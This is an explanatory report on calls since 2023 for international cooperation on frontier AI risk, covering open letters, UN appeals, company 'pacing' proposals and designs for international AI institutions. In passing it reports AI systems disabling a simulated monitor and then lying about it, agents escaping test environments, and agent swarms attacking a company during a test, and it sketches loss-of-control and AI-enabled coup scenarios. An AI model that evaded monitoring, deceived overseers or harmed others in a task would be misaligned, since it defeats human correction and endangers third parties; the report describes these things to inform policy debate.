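# Calls for international cooperation on advanced AI risk, and what governments have done about them

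## What governments are asked to do, and how to tell whether they give it priority

International cooperation on advanced AI risk means governments working together to keep the most capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Since 2023, scientists, company heads, UN officials and some national leaders have called for more of it. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

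People who make such calls often complain that governments voice concern and then do little. Guterres said on the same occasion that governments are too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Checking this complaint requires knowing what these people fear, what they want governments to do, and what would count as giving the matter priority.

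### Frontier AI and the dangers in the calls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier models will be ordinary before long. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering scientific questions, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The term "frontier AI" entered diplomacy with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union adopted. Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the data, specialists and computing power cost hundreds of millions of dollars per system.

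Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs that work, briefed representatives of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and grouped the dangers into catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the briefing.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale. For example, someone with no training in biology might get laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen from a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting and handling the materials still protects the public.

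Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts by itself) might switch off the software that monitors it because the software gets in the way of its task. Researchers have seen a small version of this in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitor and then made false statements about it.

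Such behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, because training can instil the wrong goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. For a serious loss of control, a system would also need the ability to defeat oversight, and people would have to deploy it where it could do damage. Experts disagree widely on how likely that combination is. The evidence in their report ends in December 2025. Agents have since escaped their testing environments, and *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an OECD.AI article, starts from those incidents.

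Concentration of power means that AI lets a few people, companies or states dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one way this could happen. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems loyal to the leader replaced them, the leader would not need anyone's consent.

Reducing one danger can make another worse. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, told the September meeting that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and the rest, and he asked for more open-source AI to spread control. But if anyone can download a model, anyone can misuse it. Governments that agree there is a danger may therefore want opposite policies.

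### Why the dangers cross borders, and why a few actors matter most

The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". For example, the same operating systems run in every country, so a flaw that an AI model finds in one of them exposes computers everywhere. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity, describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A frontier model also turned published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into working attacks.

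AI models also spread across borders. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, and cannot take them back once others have copied them. In October 2026, *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, a country that keeps its own companies' most dangerous model off the market gains roughly half a year before somebody, possibly abroad, releases an equivalent. A state or company that slows down for safety may also lose ground to one that does not. The United Nations panel thinks shared standards could prevent such a race to the bottom.

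The risks reach every country, but the capacity to create them is concentrated in the United States and China. By the panel's figures for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, and private firms produced 91% of the total. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies a much smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The panel counts where large clusters are located, while Epoch AI counts who owns the leading chips sold in recent years.

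Ownership is even more concentrated when measured by company. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the leading developers of frontier models together probably used less than half of the world total, according to another Epoch AI estimate, so rules that covered only those developers would miss much of the hardware.

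Some smaller economies hold a different kind of leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have neither chips nor models to bargain with, and 118 of them take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, while one among all 118 of those countries would cover almost none.

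### Forms that cooperation can take

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that ask very different things of a state.

- Shared science gives governments a common account of the evidence. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are examples, as is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes loss-of-control risk assessment among its priorities. Participants give up little and promise no action.
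- A declaration is a text that states sign without taking on legal duties. At Bletchley the signatories "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" companies to be open about their plans. No signatory can take another to court over those verbs.
- Common standards are agreed ways to test models and agreed limits on what a safe result looks like. Guterres suggested safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as a starting point, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) relates. Standards can stay voluntary, or governments can write them into law.
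- An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. It works only if both sides mean the same thing by "incident", and Bengio has asked for a common definition. A state that uses the channel has to admit that something went wrong on its territory.
- A binding agreement with verification creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it, and gives the parties means to check that the others comply. It can be narrow, such as the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council members. It can also be broad and limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.
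- A joint laboratory pools money, computers and staff from several countries to study or build advanced AI, somewhat as European states do for particle physics at CERN. It costs more than any of the other forms and raises the question of who controls the results.

States can pursue several of these at once, and most appeals combine them, including the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which has 22 signatories. How much a government gives up helps show how high a priority the issue is. Joining a scientific panel shows interest, but letting foreign inspectors into data centres is stronger evidence, because a government would hardly give up secrecy and some freedom of action for a matter it considered minor.

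### Four measures of priority

Expressed concern is what people, companies or governments say about AI risk in letters, speeches, declarations and polls. Government priority is what a government commits to the issue in law, money, staff and leaders' time.

In law, a sign of priority is a binding duty that is already in force. The United Nations panel separates hard law, such as binding legislation, from soft law, such as codes of ethics, voluntary commitments and government-endorsed guidelines. It counts more than 40 types of governance instruments and finds that they rarely measure their own effect. A long list of strategies and principles is therefore weak evidence of priority. A statute that requires developers to test models and report incidents is stronger evidence if it is enforced.

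A government's spending on AI safety has to be compared with its other spending, and it can look large or small depending on whether the comparison is with promoting AI, defence or another rare catastrophe. The figures are also hard to interpret because "AI safety" can cover work on fraud and biased hiring software as well as work on loss of control.

Staff matters because a government without its own experts depends on what companies choose to tell it. Many countries have therefore set up a safety institute, meaning any government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. But the panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Headcount can also be a misleading measure of priority if the testers have no right to see a model before its release.

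Leaders' time is the scarcest of these resources and the hardest to count. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The rise is evidence of attention, but a sentence in a speech takes seconds and may concern jobs or disinformation. If a president spent hours negotiating AI limits with a rival instead of working on trade or a war, that would be much stronger evidence of priority.

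### Three readings of a gap

A government may score low on these measures even while its representatives sign grave declarations. There are at least three explanations, and they call for different responses.

One explanation is neglect, in which the government admits the danger but fails to act on it. Guterres addressed governments in this spirit when he said at the launch of the UN panel's findings, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Neglect becomes the likely explanation when officials call the danger grave both in public and in internal papers, but still don't take inexpensive steps that need no foreign partner, such as hiring testers and requiring domestic companies to report serious incidents. Fear that a rival will cheat cannot explain why a government fails to take these steps.

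Alternatively, the government may never have shared the concern. It may have signed a declaration out of courtesy to the host, or because the wording was loose enough to suit everybody. The Bletchley text contains both a reference to the "potential" for catastrophic harm and a call for countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. Evidence that a government never shared the concern would include officials who dismiss the danger when they speak freely, budgets that are low at home as well as abroad, and documents in which "AI risk" means deepfakes or unemployment. Such a government isn't necessarily careless, since some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think that AI systems will never gain the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

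A government may also share the concern but judge cooperation futile or harmful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) starts from the point that cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China "carries its own risks". For instance, jointly testing for a dangerous ability might teach the other side how to build it. Middle-sized states have the strongest reason to think cooperation futile. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to press for guardrails against loss of control, but needs both the United States and China on board. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

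A government that distrusts cooperation is likely to spend heavily on testing and security at home while refusing international obligations. Its objections should also be specific, and should weaken if the obstacle shrinks. If it refuses because it says other countries would cheat, but keeps the same position when better ways to verify compliance appear, it probably had another reason.

A government's refusal to cooperate does not by itself reveal much about its reasons. President Trump's rejection of global rules for AI, for example, could come from disbelief in the danger or from distrust of the proposed remedy. Ministries within a government may also disagree, with the science ministry alarmed and the finance ministry not, and an explanation that is right for one government may be wrong for another.

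### The evidence and its weak points

Both the UN panel and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof of a danger may leave too little time to prevent it. A government that waits may be negligent or prudent, and it takes several kinds of evidence to tell which.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Typical weakness |
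|---|---|---|
| Official documents | What governments promised or enacted | Negotiators soften the wording until everyone can sign, which hides disagreement |
| Technical studies | Whether a danger is real, or a means of verification works | Results age within months, and laboratory conditions differ from real use |
| Record of state conduct | What governments did after they signed | Motives stay invisible, and so do secret programmes |
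| Opinion polls | How worried people are, and the salience of AI, meaning how high they rank it against other issues | Answers shift with the wording, and worry can be high while salience is low |
| Budgets | How much a government pays for one aim compared with another | Categories differ between countries, and intelligence spending rarely appears |
| Formal models of competition | What rational states would do under stated assumptions | The assumed costs and benefits largely determine the answer |
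| Political analysis | Why an issue rises or falls, including the effect of a focusing event, a sudden event that moves it up the agenda | Analysts explain outcomes in hindsight, and some are advocates |
| History of nuclear and other technologies | Whether rivals have managed a shared danger before | Cases are few, and software is easier to copy than uranium is to enrich |

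## Open letters, appeals and leaders' calls since 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, made by OpenAI, was the strongest model on the market at the time. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. No major company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

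Some critics treat the letter as a false alarm. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that three years later AI has spread and "humans are still around". That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a disaster by now, but the signatories were mainly worried about systems that did not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be valuable, because today's models misbehave in ways worth studying.

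### Scientists' appeals, 2023 to 2025

The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, the researcher who suggested the format, wanted something short enough to attract a broader consensus than a long letter could. As a result, the statement contains no measure for governments to adopt. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He hosted the Bletchley summit five months later.

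The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced more detailed requests. At the first, in England in October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, meaning things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they asked states to set up an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and agree on emergency measures, including registering models. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that other countries could verify. Eminent scientists from both leading AI powers, China and the United States, signed these statements, which is unusual, but they signed as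 individuals and could not commit their governments.

A much larger appeal for red lines followed on 22 September 2025, when Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, ten of them Nobel laureates. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to implement it. A red line could forbid a use of AI, such as mass surveillance, or a behaviour, such as a system replicating by itself. The signatories gave examples but left governments to choose the red lines. Their deadline is now less than four weeks away. In November 2026, Guterres asked for a framework within a year, in effect setting a deadline eleven months after theirs.

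In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such systems can be developed safely and strong public support for developing them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described the coalition as bipartisan. Nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or how much public support is enough, so a government that adopted the prohibition would have to invent the procedure for lifting it.

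### Requests from inside the companies

During 2026 AI companies themselves began to ask for ways to slow down. Their main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In June Anthropic published a post on the subject, and news outlets reported that the company wanted a global pause. The campaign group ControlAI corrected these reports in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, noting that the company had written only that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

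In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the tools available in case a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask for one to start. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 1,224 a day later according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 soon afterwards according to the programmer Simon Willison. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

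Other groups have tried to work out what these calls would mean in practice. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which still requires someone to specify that level. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and to prepare verification measures.

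Amodei went further on 12 September. His essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
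- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination could break the law without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But the international step is the last and least developed of the three. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to starting with a closed group of states, which would struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy.

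Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), is mostly about American law. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The legislation's most specific provision is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

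Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He also notes that Amodei says little about other countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not safely slow down for long enough by itself. The underlying disagreement is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, domestic law might achieve most of what is needed, but if it takes a decade, China has to take part.

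### The UN week of September 2026

World leaders took up the subject between Amodei's two essays. On Monday 21 September, as the General Assembly's high-level week opened, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The President of the Republic of Finland published the text, which contains three demands:

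1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
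3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Part of the leaders' wording closely resembles the employees' letter. In July the employees had written that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The leaders wrote that "industry, governments and society must act now". They turned a cautious request for an option into an appeal for action and dropped the idea of buying time.

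Reports differ on how many countries joined, partly because the text stayed open for further endorsements. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission on 22 September in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Future of Life Institute gave the number of countries as 22 on 24 September. Either more leaders had signed by then, or names were counted as countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not joined at the time of Stanciuc's report.

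In his farewell address to world leaders on Tuesday 22 September, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The term "pacing" had spread from a letter by company staff to the head of the United Nations in eight weeks. His November request falls to his successor because his term ends this month.

On Wednesday 23 September, Bengio and three company heads briefed representatives of the Security Council's members at a session France organised. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Xinhua reports that he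 also asked for common ways to measure capabilities and for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

Amodei's proposals that day were more international than either of his essays. He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments, global standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, argued for compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also warned against basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery. The four speakers disagreed about openness, but all of them wanted better information about incidents, which is probably the easiest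 request for rival governments to accept.

### How specific the requests are

Over three and a half years, the appeals moved from expressing a shared worry towards calling for an international institution whose tasks would include verification, though they did not become steadily more precise.

| Call | Who would act | Line or threshold | Date or duration | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
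| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies, otherwise governments | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | None |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | None | None | None |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | States, through an international body | Left to states | None | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments and an independent organisation | Left to governments | Agreement by the end of 2026 | "Robust" enforcement, without detail |
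| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree and the public supports it | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government, with other countries | None | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Companies, governments, perhaps a new institution | "Capability thresholds", undefined | None | None |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | US lawmakers and a government agency | "Significantly greater capabilities" | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Government may block training or release |

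The oldest letter has the clearest threshold and duration. The leaders' text is stronger on institutions but demands little, since a government that agrees to "explore" something commits to a discussion at most. The leaders' first demand is that companies develop protocols with "mandatory" testing, but only lawmakers can make testing mandatory for competing companies, and the leaders do not ask them to. Press reports sometimes made the text sound firmer than it is. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, wrote that the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, a word they did not use.

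Vagueness can be useful at this stage, since governments could hardly agree on a capability threshold in a one-page statement, but it also means that nobody can yet say what would count as ignoring the call.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In September he had told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he wanted product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, rather than a system of government approvals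 to discipline the industry. He also thinks the fear is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and licences cost much the same for a small company as for a large one and so can keep newcomers out. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to "cement their market position". The timing of their warnings has added to the suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic published its June post days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. By September, Anthropic was winning the AI race, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*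 (2026), and a rule that slows every company down benefits whichever is ahead.

Some details of Amodei's plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that federal law should be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. An industry that wants to capture its regulator would normally seek a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies from lawsuits. Amodei would also give the power to block models to a government that has already used its powers against Anthropic. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model.

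Liability alone is also a doubtful substitute, because courts award damages only after the harm and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The capture argument seems a good reason to keep companies from drafting the thresholds and exemptions, but not to ignore a danger that scientists with no shares in those companies also describe.

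### Companies that warn and keep building

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI, and their companies then built much more powerful systems. Karpf thinks the companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves. He writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

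The companies reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" explicitly accept that no single laboratory can realistically drop out. Anthropic has made the same point about countries, saying that a meaningful slowdown "would require multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

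This explains why a company would not stop, but it could make smaller sacrifices alone, and Anthropic has made a few. It has let evaluators in, delayed one large training run by six weeks, and promised as an experiment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Karpf doubts the value of the evaluators too. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. So far the companies have given up much less than their descriptions of the danger would seem to justify, so their requests for compulsory rules deserve more attention than their voluntary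 gestures.

### The complaint that the calls are too weak

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September appeals and said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable when the harm is significant. He also wants to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets.

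Aguirre's list, unlike the Finnish and Norwegian text, consists of measures governments can take at home without a treaty. Market exclusion is especially relevant to the countries that signed the September call. Few of them have a frontier developer to regulate, but Germany, Canada and Spain all have customers that American companies want to keep.

Defenders of the milder texts can answer that licensing and criminal penalties would probably have kept many of the 20 governments from signing on the same day, and that a standing institution could tighten its standards later. Amodei objects to a halt because he expects authoritarian states to build the technology first if democracies stop. Lifland, who also wants more than the current calls offer, answers that an early American pause would show China that the United States was serious, though neither man can test his guess about Beijing's reaction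 in advance. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible.

### What signatures are worth as evidence

Signing a letter is easy. Adding up the signatories of successive letters also exaggerates how many people are worried, because some people sign several. Bengio, for example, signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call for red lines. Signatures do show that a view has become respectable among people who know the technology. An appeal is more informative when it goes against the person's interests or earlier opinions, as when Amodei, who had dismissed a slowdown in 2023, asked for one in 2026.

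Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language of the employees' letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees therefore risked little by signing. The letter is good evidence of what the companies were willing to request, but weaker evidence of what their staff would demand against management's wishes.

The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, but it binds no government. Voters and journalists can still measure the signatories against it by asking whether they have made testing compulsory at home or begun to share incident reports.

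Missing signatures are just as hard to interpret. France did not sign the September call, although it organised the Security Council session two days later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign either, though he said in the same week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

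## Proposed international institutions and how each would work

The leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked UN member states to explore a new international institution without describing one. Researchers had by then been drafting designs for three years. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight jobs that an international organisation might do, from safety research to control over the inputs of AI development, and grouped them into four bodies:

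- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a common view of the opportunities and dangers.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and give access to societies that cannot develop it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they need for work on making AI safer.

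The eleven authors, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, raised doubts about each body. The Collaborative, for example, would have to bring powerful AI to poorer countries without spreading it to people who would misuse it. None of the four bodies would have the job of stopping AI development.

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. It also warns that states now tend to extend existing bodies and rules instead of creating new ones, and that the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

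Most proposals start from an existing organisation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks for lessons in nuclear safety, climate, trade and public health. A precedent shows that states once agreed to something similar, but not that the same arrangement would work for AI. Many scholars therefore think it would be a mistake to copy any single institution, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), and several overlapping bodies may end up governing AI.

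### A scientific panel

The usual model for an international scientific panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess climate research for governments. Any government could join the AI panel and nominate experts. Ho and colleagues would like broad geographic representation in its decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. France and Canada planned an AI version of the IPCC in 2018, but the plan turned into a different body, the Global Partnership on AI.

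The panel would control only its own text, which should inform policy without prescribing it. At the IPCC, government representatives and scientists approve the key documents line by line, and every change has to be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This lets governments soften the wording, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. The arrangement is also cheap, because the IPCC's authors work unpaid. Voluntary contributions from governments cover most of the other costs.

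An AI panel would spend most of its first year on preparation. Ho and colleagues suggest workshops, research agendas and a "Conceptual Framework" to give researchers from different fields a common language. Regular reports would follow. The proposals that the Institute for Law & AI reviews include one by Kemp and others for a full assessment every three years and quick reports on urgent questions. Another, by Mulgan and others, adds a standard database of AI incidents, a register of crucial systems and model laws that countries could adopt.

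The main weakness of an IPCC-style panel on AI is that there may be no consensus to report. Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and a recent report by 234 of its scientists drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, and companies hold much of the evidence. The panel would need a developer's consent to study an unreleased model, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission. Under pressure to agree, the panel's members might produce a bland report or quarrel in public.

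Ho and colleagues reply that a less formal panel could move faster and attract less political interference. Others see the thin research as a reason to start with a panel. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues for putting international risk research before regulation. A panel can also be useful without consensus if it shows governments exactly where experts disagree. The United Nations has since created such a panel, so this design is the furthest along of the four.

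### A standards and inspection agency

People who propose an international AI agency with inspectors usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the fullest version of the proposal. Belfield's International AI Agency would develop standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and promote research and access to the technology. Promoting research and access would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

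The agency would inspect individual projects, meaning companies and their data centres. Trager and others propose certifying whole countries instead, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states regulate aviation. This is less intrusive, and states would have a way to enforce it. They can keep flights from uncertified countries out of their airspace, and Ho and colleagues suggest they could likewise refuse AI imports from countries that fail certification.

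Belfield expects the first members to be the United States and its allies. He would like every state with frontier developers to join, but thinks rivalry, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and fear of espionage will probably keep China out. Members' dues fund most of the IAEA's work and could fund an AI agency too.

He describes five phases, so the first year would look modest:

1. National safety institutes test the newest models.
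2. The institutes build secure ways to share data and results.
3. Governments turn the best methods into common standards at the AI summits.
4. Monitoring starts with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised.
5. Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres.

Belfield concedes that the whole process could take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model text for inspections. Guterres wants a much faster timetable.

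#### Chips as the price of membership

An agency needs a way to make countries join and comply. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against an ally. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the IAEA, and also that states can decline its most intrusive inspections.

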